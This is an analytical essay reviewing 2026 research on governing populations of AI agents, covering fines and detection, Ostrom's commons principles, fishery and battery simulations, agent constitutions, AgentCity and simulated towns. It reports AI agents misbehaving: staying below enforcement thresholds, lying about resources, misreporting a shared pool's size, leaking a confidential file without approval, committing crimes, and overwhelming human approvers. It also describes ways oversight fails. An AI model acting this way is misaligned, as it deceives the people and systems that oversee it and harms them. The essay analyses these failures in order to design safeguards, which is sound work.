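The probability that a violation is penalized is the chance that somebody notices it, times the chance that they report it, times the chance that the report succeeds. In an earlier study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime. They reported only 11 of 260 crimes, even though the signed record proved every report. Reporting was also risky, because offenders attacked agents that had reported them. Buyers in a market with fixed prices may not even know that they have anything to report.

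Agents can also learn the threshold for intervention and stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the exact triggers to stay hidden, as in a financial audit. Pierucci and colleagues want public rules, so that agents can predict the consequences of their actions and outsiders can check the institution. A designer can partly meet both aims by publishing the prohibitions and penalties but not the thresholds, roughly as the notices in the Cournot experiment did. Outsiders then have to trust whoever inspects the thresholds.

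### Mistaken and captured judges

Fining innocent agents is unfair and weakens deterrence. Suppose the judge fines 10% of innocent agents. With a fine of 50, an honest agent expects to lose 5, so a violation adds only (*p* − 0.1) × 50 to what it expects to pay, where *p* is the probability of detection. To deter a violation that gains the agent 20, *p* must exceed 50%, up from 40% without false fines. Pierucci and colleagues set their oracle to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some violations early on.

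Fixed formulas can't be used to determine whether a legal summary is accurate or research is careless. For such questions, Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges, though agents might manipulate them. The researchers want independent bodies to provide these judges and test them strictly.

A judge may also serve one of the parties. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the platform. The host blocked crimes, kept the only log and ruled on reports. While the host was honest, no crimes occurred. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports that its agents made. The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked the record for itself and none had a say in cases against its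 own agents.

That outcome followed from the rules the researchers had programmed, and they had also helped design the record system they were testing. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Agents from the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host never upheld any. No agent proposed removing the host's agents. An operator should therefore not count on agents to resist a corrupt judge. Dividing the judge's powers, as constitutions do, is a more promising safeguard.

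### New identities and lasting harm

A fine does little to deter an agent that can abandon its identity and the record attached to it. If a new identity costs 5, an agent facing a fine of 50 can switch identities and lose only 5, so it would still profit from a violation that gains it 20, even if detection were certain. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every identity to a legal owner, including those of agents created by other agents. The owner still owes the fine after the agent has gone, and has less to gain from running one agent under several names. Requiring a deposit also helps, because the institution already holds the money.

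Fines cannot repair some harms. Deterrence depends on how the sanction compares with the agent's gain, not on the victim's loss. Suppose an agent would gain 20 by publishing a hospital's patient records. A fine of 50 with a 45% chance of detection gives an expected fine of 22.5, which exceeds the gain, but if the agent miscalculates or doesn't care, the records stay public. Such acts need to be prevented. Tomašev and colleagues suggest controlled gateways between the agents' market and the outside world, automatic halts when activity looks dangerous, and human approval for actions with real consequences. They also warn that a capable system could send human approvers more requests than they can check.

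### Values as well as penalties

The usual reply to these problems is that institutions can be combined with agents' own values. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in their market to be individually aligned as well as subject to the market's rules. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar also allows for internal motives, because it includes the guilt or pride an agent attaches to an act in that agent's payoffs. Pierucci and colleagues think AI agents may have no reliable equivalent of these feelings, so their proposal relies on formal penalties.

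Even a modest reluctance to break rules would considerably lower the detection rate needed to deter an agent. If breaking a rule gains the agent 20 and the fine is 50, detection has to exceed 40%. If the agent's reluctance offsets 10 of that gain, detection only has to exceed 20%. Values help most where nobody is watching. Penalties are most useful for agents whose developers never gave them the right values.

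One experiment, reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), suggests that a written rule can sometimes prevent violations without any penalty. A planning agent had a confidential file and could pass it to a specialist in its own organisation or, for a better result, to one outside, which required approval. When given no rule, the agent sent the file outside without approval in 46 of 384 episodes. With a detailed written rule, it never tried to. A program that checked each action against the original permissions also prevented every violation, but the agent still tried to break the restriction in 51 episodes.

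This doesn't contradict the Cournot result. The file rule concerned one specific act, and the agent could do almost as well by asking for approval. The market prohibition covered a pattern across many rounds, and the same prompt included an instruction for each firm to maximise its profit. In Abdullah X's test, one agent also made all the decisions, so the test can't show whether a population of agents would follow a written rule.

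Penalties can also weaken values. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. This was apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and the number stayed high after the fines ended. An AI agent that reads in a manifest that the penalty for a leak is 50 might likewise treat the penalty as a price. Developers could test this by giving agents the same rule with and without a fine and comparing how they behave when nobody can detect a violation.

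Pierucci and colleagues suggest turning penalties into values by training new agents on records of agents that behaved well under an institution. The new agents might then keep complying where no institution enforces the rules. But they would also learn to copy any behavior the institution had wrongly judged to be good. If the oracle had watched only market shares, for example, the best-looking records could include those of firms that shared out both products and kept the price at 70.

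## Shared resources and self-government

In the Cournot experiment, researchers wrote the rules and a program enforced them. Elinor Ostrom, who helped devise the grammar of rules behind that program, is better known for studying people who wrote and enforced their own rules. Farmers, fishers and herders in many countries worked out how to share water, fish or grazing land, and some of their arrangements lasted for centuries. If AI agents could do the same with computing time and other shared resources, operators would have much less to design.

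### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a common-pool resource as one from which it is hard to exclude users and in which whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. A fishery meets this definition, but a published theorem does not, because reading it doesn't use it up.

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that freedom to use such a resource ruins it. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the profit but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so every herder adds cows until the grass is gone. Many readers concluded that only a private owner or a state could prevent this. Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture open to anybody, whereas most real pastures belonged to a community with its own rules. She compared communities that lasted with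 those that failed and arrived at eight principles. The table adapts the short version in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) and adds an example for agents.

| Principle | What it means for people | An equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | Only agents with a registered key can draw on a compute budget |
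| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use depend on the state of the resource | Rate limits tighten when a server is busy |
| Collective choice | Those whom the rules affect take part in setting them | Agents, or their owners, vote on how to divide the compute |
| Monitoring | Somebody checks both the users and the resource | A log shows what each agent took and how much is left |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little and repeated ones cost more | An agent that floods a shared memory gets a warning, then slower access, then a suspension |
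| Ways to settle disputes | Users can get a quick and cheap ruling | An agent can contest the deletion of its memory entry |
| The right to organise | Higher authorities respect the users' own rules | The platform does not override quotas that a group has agreed |
| Nested layers | Small groups run local matters inside larger ones | A company divides compute among teams, and each team divides its share |

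Cuadros and colleagues describe their scheme for approving shared memories as a commons of this kind, with a boundary between private and shared memory, records of each memory's origin for monitoring, and a human who settles conflicts. The scheme also has graduated requirements for approving a memory, but these control what enters the store, whereas Ostrom's graduated sanctions penalize people who keep breaking the rules.

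Digital resources differ from pastures in important ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents that shares a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. If the agents use up the credits, they can't use the service again until the pool resets the next day. A shared memory doesn't shrink when agents read it, but it becomes less useful as they fill it with rubbish.

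Many digital resources also have an owner who can impose a quota. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents on a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent may request between 2 and 8 units, and the server cuts everyone's allocation if they request too much in total. Its owner could avoid the problem by capping each request at 4 units. Ostrom's approach is more useful where the owner can't tell who needs what, or has little power over the users. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that went down under traffic from AI companies' programs competing to download training data.

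### A lake with five boats

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes.

| What the agents do | Stock before fishing | Total catch | Left in the lake | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| One takes 30, the others 10 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| All go back to taking 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

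One month of greed by one boat is enough to ruin the lake if everybody then returns to the old habit. A stock of *S* tonnes holds steady if the total catch *C* satisfies

2(*S* − *C*) = *S*, so *C* = *S*/2

To preserve the lake, the agents can therefore take half of the fish in it, which comes to 10 tonnes each only when the lake is full. When the lake holds 60 tonnes, half is 6 tonnes each, and the stock would stay at 60. To bring it back to 100 in a single month, they would have to cut their catch to 2 tonnes each.

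Suppose they do. The greedy agent gains 20 tonnes in the first month and gives up 8 in the second, so it is 12 ahead. The other four have each lost 8, and the group as a whole is down 20. The greedy agent therefore gains from overfishing even when the others repair the damage immediately, and a fine would have to exceed 12 tonnes to stop it, assuming the group catches every offender. If the agents also know which month is the last, none of them has a selfish reason to leave any fish uncaught that month.

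### GovSim, the first large test

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language-model agents fish this lake. Their simulation, GovSim, also includes a pasture and a polluted river that follow the same arithmetic. Five agents running the same model chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. A run lasted 12 months unless the stock fell below five tonnes, when the resource was lost for good.

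Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for the full year in only 8 of 15 runs. Most of the others never did, and many used up the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they took. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did helped considerably, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%.

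In another test, a newcomer joined four established agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. GPT-4o groups survived in 5 of 15 runs, three fewer than without the newcomer. That small a drop is weak evidence that the newcomer made survival less likely, but the catches also became much less equal. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

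van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, 2025) largely reproduced these results and found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. If bad arithmetic was the main problem, one might expect newer models to have solved it. The 2026 experiments test this under harder conditions, such as scarcity and unequal power.

### Agents that write their own laws

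Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents make laws for a fishery. After each harvest, the agents discussed what to do and could propose laws written as short programs. A checker tested each law on a copy of the fishery, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority stayed in force. Laws could cap catches, fine agents, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each agent needed seven tonnes of fish a round, and any agent that could not cover this from its catch or savings dropped out permanently.

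Rehm ran eight models from four developers, five times each, on three versions of the lake. The percentages are the share of runs in which the fishery lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Catch it can sustain by the end | What five agents need | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

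The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance amounts to nine more successes in 40 runs. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the result is promising but not established. Rehm calls the outcome "intact-community survival", which makes it sound slightly better than it is, because it includes groups that expelled members before they could starve.

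On the fatal lake, a sustainable catch of 28 tonnes feeds exactly four agents. Without savings, the group had to expel someone or let someone starve. Agents often proposed expulsion, but across all three lakes only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed when the preview named who would be expelled. On the fatal lake, 91 of the 118 such laws would have expelled at least two members at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

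Rehm then took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come in a later round and the preview showed nobody leaving. Two-thirds of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had not overlooked it.

Two changes each raised survival on the fatal lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. When agents reasoned at greater length, they proposed and passed more expulsions, and all 11 successful groups had lost members. When agents started with a treasury of 100 tonnes, they mostly passed laws to share it out, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, but this increase could be due to chance. Saving in good times seems to be a better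 safeguard than having an efficient way to expel members.

### Electing a leader

Most experiments in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) had eight agents fishing for up to six rounds. Four were candidates with attitudes that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates proposed plans and the other four agents voted. Every agent received the winning plan, but none had to follow it. Only the leader saw the true catches afterwards, and in half the experiments the prompt allowed agents to lie about such information.

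Groups of AI agents with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and their fisheries lasted 128.6% longer. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group. But the leaderless groups also had no plan, no report on the harvest, and no altruistic members, so some of the gain may come from these differences rather than from the elections.

In the GPT-4o groups told to be truthful, elected leaders did worse than a cooperative leader appointed permanently, but much better than a competitive one. Under the permanent cooperative leader, the catch averaged 221 tonnes and the fishery survived in 90% of runs. Under elected leaders, the catch averaged 179 tonnes and the fishery survived in 63% of runs. Under the permanent competitive leader, the catch averaged 101 tonnes and the fishery usually collapsed in the first round. These results make elections attractive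 mainly when nobody can tell in advance what a leader will be like.

### Bosses and kings

Faulkner's leaders could only persuade, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent real power, using a design that Ostrom and two colleagues had tried on people in 2011. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each may take up to $30 a round. After each of 12 rounds, the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. A "boss" has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie.

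Across 11 models, the share of runs in which the pool survived was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport. Among the six models that Borah analyses most closely, kings misstated the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. The names don't seem to explain this, because two models behaved the same way when Borah renamed the king "Agent D".

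Greed alone doesn't explain it either. An agent's payoff each round is

*z*/3 + *R*/4

where *z* is what it takes and *R* is what remains after everyone has taken their share. Suppose the others leave $60. A king that takes it all earns 20 and ends the game. A king that takes nothing earns 15, and the pool returns to $120. If the others keep leaving $60, the king can earn 15 in each of the 12 rounds, or 180 in total. Even a completely selfish king should wait until the last round.

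GPT-4o came close to doing that, and its pool survived in all five runs with an ordinary king. GPT-4o-mini took about 96% of what remained and ended the game almost immediately, although it had answered every question correctly in a separate test on how much an agent can sustainably take. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run as a boss but in none as a king. People in the 2011 experiment took $18 on average as kings, even though they played only one round and would have gained by taking everything.

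Agents need more than arithmetic to share a resource well, and a model that behaves well among equals may not when it has more power. An operator could cap what any agent may take, regardless of rank, and let every agent check the state of the resource directly instead of relying on a report from the most powerful agent.

### A shared battery

Equal agents can also harm themselves. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents act as households with solar power. Each had its own battery and access to a shared reserve of up to 60 kilowatt-hours. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken. The researchers told them to keep their own power supply going throughout the run and warned them that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone.

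The reserve grew each round by

*rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

where *S* is the energy in it, *K* its capacity and *r* the speed of renewal. Growth is greatest when the reserve is half full. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, and the researchers varied *r* so that the greatest possible growth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17.

Groups running GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve in the first two settings and overdrew it in the other two. In the harshest setting, 29 of 30 runs left it effectively empty, although the gap was at first only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round. Each agent could have covered its share by saving less than half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used at night. Nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the run and fell on the same agents.

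Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how purely self-interested agents would act, depending on how much they cared about the future. If such agents value each round at 95% of the one before, the reserve survives. At 90%, they drain it about as badly as the language models did. The researchers say the models' result looks like impatience, but they don't infer that the models contain such a number. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for Gemini but did not help the other two models.

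### Why the results differ

Scarcity explains much of the difference in outcomes. Agents managed fairly well while the resource could supply what they needed, but their self-made laws and self-restraint both broke down when it couldn't. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that the ratio of capacity to population, which an operator can know before starting any agents, also determines whether more sophisticated agents do better or worse than simple ones.

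Group size matters too. In the shared-resource game that Willis and colleagues simulated, groups of 64 did far worse than groups of four. Each agent in a group of *n* can take a restrained share of the stock, 1/(2*n*), or twice as much. Doubling its share takes an extra 12.5% of the stock in a group of four, which the others will notice, but only 0.8% in a group of 64. Even when every strategy in a group of 64 came from instructions to be public-spirited, Gemini's strategies achieved only half the possible welfare, though Claude's and GPT's did well.

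Talking helped in GovSim, and the lack of it may have hurt the households with the shared battery. But Rehm's agents talked before every vote and still failed on the fatal lake. Talking seems to help when some arrangement would leave everyone better off, and to help much less when somebody has to lose.

Similar agents can also waste a resource even when their interests don't conflict. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made them crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026)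 reports the opposite failure, in which agents leave available capacity unused. Ostrom's principles were meant for people tempted to take too much. Sanctions would do little for agents that misjudge what the others will do, and assigning agents to roads at random would work better.

### Which of Ostrom's conditions do agents meet?

Monitoring is easier with agents than with people, because software can record every request with almost no effort. Graduated sanctions are also easy to program. Boundaries are harder to enforce. If quotas apply to each agent rather than each operator, an operator who has used up one agent's quota can start another agent. The right to organise is the least secure, because agents depend entirely on operators, who can rewrite their rules, prompts and memories at any time.

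The communities that Ostrom studied had other advantages that she more or less took for granted in her list. A fisher knows where the fish spawn and which neighbour cheats, and expects to fish the same waters for decades. An agent's knowledge comes from its training, prompt and memory. The agents that shared the battery saw its current level but had no record of how much each had drawn.

How long an agent will keep running matters most. On the lake, the greedy boat gains 20 tonnes this month and loses 8 the next. If an operator will replace the boat's agent at the end of the month, that agent loses nothing. The loss falls on its successor and ultimately on the person it works for, who still needs fish. The agent can leave its successor good notes on the state of the lake, but writing them doesn't give it a reason to care about next month's loss.

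An agent's owner does have a long future and a stake in the resource, and can instruct the agent to take both into account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents may ignore sustainability entirely unless the task includes it. But an owner who includes it loses out to those who don't, like the captains who turned back to spare the whales. Owners therefore need rules that bind all of them, like the ones Ostrom's communities made for themselves.

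### Self-government by whom?

Ostrom's third principle is that people affected by the rules should have a say in them. In her cases, the same people fished, voted on the rules and ate the catch. With AI agents, these roles are split between the agents and their users. Willis and colleagues imagine many AI assistants, each sending requests to a shared online service for a different user. When the assistants overuse the service, it slows down for everyone, and the users have to wait.

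The assistants could govern themselves on their users' behalf. They know how urgent each job is and can renegotiate whenever demand changes, while no user could approve thousands of small decisions a day. This is a strong argument for letting them adjust quotas from minute to minute.

It is much weaker for deciding who loses access. If Rehm's five agents each fished for a village, expelling one would leave its village without fish. Rehm found that one sentence in the prompt could decide such votes. On the fatal lake, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time with no added sentence, 91% after one about duty to the community, and 2.5% after one about self-interest. Whoever writes the prompts can decide the outcome while the agents appear to govern themselves. An operator could also create a majority by starting more agents, so votes would at least have to be given to owners rather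 than to instances.

A sensible division of authority would follow Ostrom's principle of nested layers. The users, or a body that answers to them, would decide the total amount of the resource, how to divide it and the grounds for exclusion. The agents would trade and adjust within those limits. Willis and colleagues likewise think that people should oversee the general policy an agent follows, not each of its actions.

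Some of the people affected may have no agent. In other road experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, people shared the two roads with agents and increasingly took the one that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. The agents' users would have lost time in that case, but agents sharing a lake or a power grid could just as easily leave less for everyone else. An assembly of the agents' owners would have no reason to take that loss into account.

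## Constitutions, votes and the separation of powers

States adopt constitutions partly to stop an assembly from ignoring the people it leaves out. A political constitution creates offices, divides powers among them and sets the procedure for changing the rules. Researchers have begun to design such constitutions for AI agents, and one company has run simulated towns of agents under a simple one.

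### Two meanings of "constitution"

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. The list helps form the character of one developer's model, but it creates no offices and doesn't bind anyone else's agents. The "constitutional" regime in the Cournot experiment was closer to such a list than to a state's constitution, since it consisted of prohibitions in each firm's prompt.

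Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, defines a constitution for a whole population of agents. Its rules bind every agent that joins, whoever built it, and control how members make, change and repeal ordinary rules. The constitution is harder to change than ordinary rules, a property called entrenchment, and something separate from the agents enforces it while they run. Ghoroghi sees it as a complement to constitutions that align individual agents, because good alignment makes agents better members of a society, but no state has relied on its citizens' good character alone.

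In a building where agents negotiate over the heating, a tenant's agent might have the power to relax the agreed temperature range by up to one degree, while the constitution fixes that limit. Ghoroghi decides which rules to entrench by adapting a test that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962. A rule belongs in the constitution if the worst harm that today's parties could do to others by changing it exceeds the worst harm from being unable to change it. A minimum winter temperature would probably qualify, because future tenants can't take part in today's negotiation.

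### Dividing offices among copies

Montesquieu argued in 1748 that nobody is free where the same body makes the laws, carries them out and judges disputes. James Madison added in 1788 that the officials in each branch need both the means and a motive to resist the other branches.

A team of agents can divide its work in the same way. One agent writes the rules for releasing code, another releases it, and a third decides on objections. This gives some protection even if all three are copies of one model. An attacker who tricks the releasing agent with a doctored message doesn't also control the agent that decides on objections, and no agent has enough access to do everything alone.

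But copies that share a flaw can still fail together. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of dangerous proposals, and half of those misses come from a shared flaw. All three then miss about 5%, instead of the 0.1% they would miss if they erred independently, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 5%. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that verifiers compromised in the same way can approve harmful proposals while appearing to follow the correct procedure. It recommends using verifiers with different operators, legal jurisdictions and software, and rotating them.

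Copies of an AI model also lack the motive Madison relied on. Politicians defend the powers of their office partly because their careers depend on it, and copies have no careers. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, agents complained about a corrupt host but never proposed removing its agents. A developer who wants one agent to resist another will probably have to train or instruct it to do so.

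### Institutional alignment

Developers usually align a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. In their March 2026 essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all belong to a research team at Google, compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which developers would put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Agents would follow the rules of a role, as people do in a courtroom. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles.

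Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could test whether a government agency's risk assessments respect the constitution. Each system would have explicit values, such as transparency or due process, and people would hold some of the roles. The case for this is strongest where people can't keep up with the AI systems they oversee. For example, Evans and colleagues doubt that a financial regulator's staff with spreadsheets could detect collusion among AI trading systems.

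The essay reports no test of these institutions, and its courtroom comparison omits that courts care who fills each role. Judges step aside from cases involving their relatives, and lawyers question jurors about their biases. Likewise, an inspecting AI may share the blind spots of the company's AI if both run the same model.

Earlier research by Evans and colleagues offers a possible answer. They found that reasoning models improve by staging an internal debate among different points of view, so copies of one model in opposing roles might also catch each other's errors. This is plausible for slips in reasoning that are obvious once someone looks for them, but less plausible for mistakes that every point of view inside the model shares.

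### AgentCity

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a much more detailed design, meant for populations whose agents have different owners. They want to solve what they call the "Logic Monopoly", in which agents plan work, do it and judge the results entirely among themselves, so no person can see or correct what happens. Ruan's (2026) companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, applies the term to a single agent that plans, acts and evaluates its own work. The difference matters because a second agent can check the first, but it can't show people what the whole population is doing.

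AgentCity writes its rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single party can alter it. It has three branches:

| Branch | Who runs it | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Agents | Divide a goal into tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Cannot change the voting procedure or how the system scores their work |
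| Execution | Software | Assigns tasks to bidders, checks results and freezes suspicious work | Cannot alter the contracts |
| Adjudication | A panel of at least five people | Orders sanctions, lifts freezes and amends the constitution | Cannot start legislation or carry out tasks |

A proposal needs five sponsors. After up to three rounds of debate, each agent can cast one vote, ranking all the options. At least 60% of agents must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes if a program finds no conflict with the constitution.

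Every agent has a human owner who is responsible for it, and any agent or tool that it creates has the same owner. Owners put down a deposit, which they can lose if their agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent serves its owner and most owners act in good faith, the population as a whole will serve human purposes. But sellers' agents that keep prices high may be faithfully serving owners who act in good faith. Buyers then depend on the panel to notice the high prices and treat them as a problem.

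The powers are also less separate than they appear in the table. The panel that judges violations can also amend the constitution, which is close to the combination that Montesquieu feared. Four "clerk" agents supplied by the system register members, run debates, provide the evidence and turn decisions into contracts. The clerks can't vote, but they can influence the voters through the evidence they choose. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trustworthy and leave corrupt clerks to later work. They also calculate that bribing a majority of the panel would cost 67–80% of the value of the project at stake and conclude that bribery would be irrational, but a briber who could seize the whole value would still profit.

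Ruan and Zhang registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and describe their experiment as in progress. So far they report only pilot studies with five agents, which they say showed the experiment was feasible. The main experiment will run ten times at each of four levels of governance, with 200 agents sharing a pool of resources for 200 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers will remove 20 of the most reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones, five of which will vote as a bloc. They predict that agents under the full system will complete more than 80% of their project milestones and that agents without governance will complete fewer than 40%.

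Even if the experiment succeeds, it can't show how real judges would behave, because a fixed formula will stand in for the human panel. The final level of governance also introduces the panel and the financial incentives at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. And the hostile bloc will submit identical rankings, which are the easiest kind of coordination to detect.

Both researchers belong to the NetX Foundation, and the companion paper proposes running agent economies on NetX's blockchain, using its token, $NETX, for deposits and fines. Their interest in the platform is a good reason to wait for results, preferably independent ones.

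### Five towns with a town hall

Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026) calls an enterprise AI startup, put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had a constitution and votes, according to the company's May 2026 account, *Emergence World*. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. A technical paper from the company, also titled *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), gives the rules in full.

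Agents died if they ran out of energy, and they needed credits to recharge. Theft, violence and arson were illegal but possible. The constitution had five articles and made voting a duty. A proposal passed if 70% of all agents supported it, and a hidden administrator, itself an AI agent, carried it out.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes and new constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
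| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number of votes, with some dissent; 12 articles |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes and the most dissent; 15 articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals; no articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes; no articles |

The crime figures come from the company's account. For the mixed town, the technical paper counts 237.

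Emergence AI had supplied the town hall, the constitution and the voting rule, so the agents mostly used an existing government rather than forming their own. That government had no separation of powers. The same 70% vote could pass an ordinary rule, amend the constitution or remove an agent, so nothing was entrenched by Ghoroghi's definition, and there was no independent court.

Emergence AI thinks the near-unanimous voting in the Claude town suggests that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals. That may be right, and near-unanimity is to be expected if copies share a judgement. But 332 votes on 58 proposals averages fewer than six votes per proposal. A proposal passed automatically once its author and six others supported it, so the other three agents may often have had no chance to vote against it. The agents weren't entirely honest either. Akkil and colleagues checked their statements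 against payment records and found 18 cases in which an agent claimed to be poor while holding credits, more than in any other town.

These results can't show whether the constitution or the votes helped, because every town had both and only the models differed. Emergence AI ran each town several times and says the general pattern held, but it gives figures for only one run of each. It also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. The prompts encouraged trouble by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though they added that violence was a crime. One of the ten roles, Anchor, had instructions to provoke conflict, and the agent in that role committed most of the crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town.

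Emergence AI also suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from others, because agents running Claude committed crimes only in the mixed town. The evidence for this is thin. One of these agents, Kade, committed three offences in 4,122 actions, all against an agent that had twice burned down Kade's home. Such retaliation doesn't show that Kade had adopted the other agent's norms. The company presents its findings as examples and makes no causal claims about the models.

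### One agent, one vote

The simulated towns had a fixed population, but in an open network an operator can gain votes by starting more agents. If one operator runs 501 of 1,000 voting agents, it wins every majority vote. Under AgentCity's 60% turnout rule, 301 agents could be enough, because a vote between two options is valid with only 600 voters.

A much smaller bloc can win most close votes. If an operator runs 50 of the 1,000 agents and the other 950 each choose at random between two options, the operator's side needs 451 of those 950 votes for a majority, and gets at least that many about 94% of the time.

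*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which an attacker controlled only a minority of the agents, but those agents argued so confidently that they drew the others towards the attacker's choice.

One defence is to give newcomers' votes less weight. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for shared knowledge bases, agents earn voting weight by doing work that passes review. But if a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established agent's, 10,000 newcomers still outvote 99 established agents. AgentCity requires a deposit for each agent, which makes votes more expensive but also lets a rich operator buy more of them.

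AgentCity also looks for blocs by checking whether agents rank the options in unusually similar ways. This should catch careless cheating, but the calculation assumes that honest agents' rankings are independent. Copies of one model with different owners may rank the options alike without coordinating, so the system could flag honest agents and miss an operator that gives its agents varied instructions.

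### Agents, operators or the people affected

Suppose the 1,000 agents schedule deliveries in a town of 20,000 people. One firm runs 501 of them, and 499 shops run one each. The voters have to decide whether to allow deliveries at night.

| Who votes | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The firm decides alone | Starting agents creates votes |
| Operators | The firm has one vote in 500 | Shell companies create votes, and residents have none |
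| Affected people | Residents decide, including those who own shops | Few may vote, and somebody must decide who is affected |

As with a shared resource, agents can settle details that change by the minute, such as which van uses a loading bay next, and operators can divide costs among themselves. But neither group has a good claim to decide how much night-time noise other people must put up with.

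*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews research on DAOs, organisations whose members vote through a blockchain. Turnout averaged only 6.3%, and the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. Agents could raise turnout by reading proposals and voting on people's behalf, though a few sophisticated agents might then dominate.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system in which only verified people decide whether a particular agent may run. In each period, people spend a special currency either to keep the agent running or to stop it. The strength of each side is

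*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

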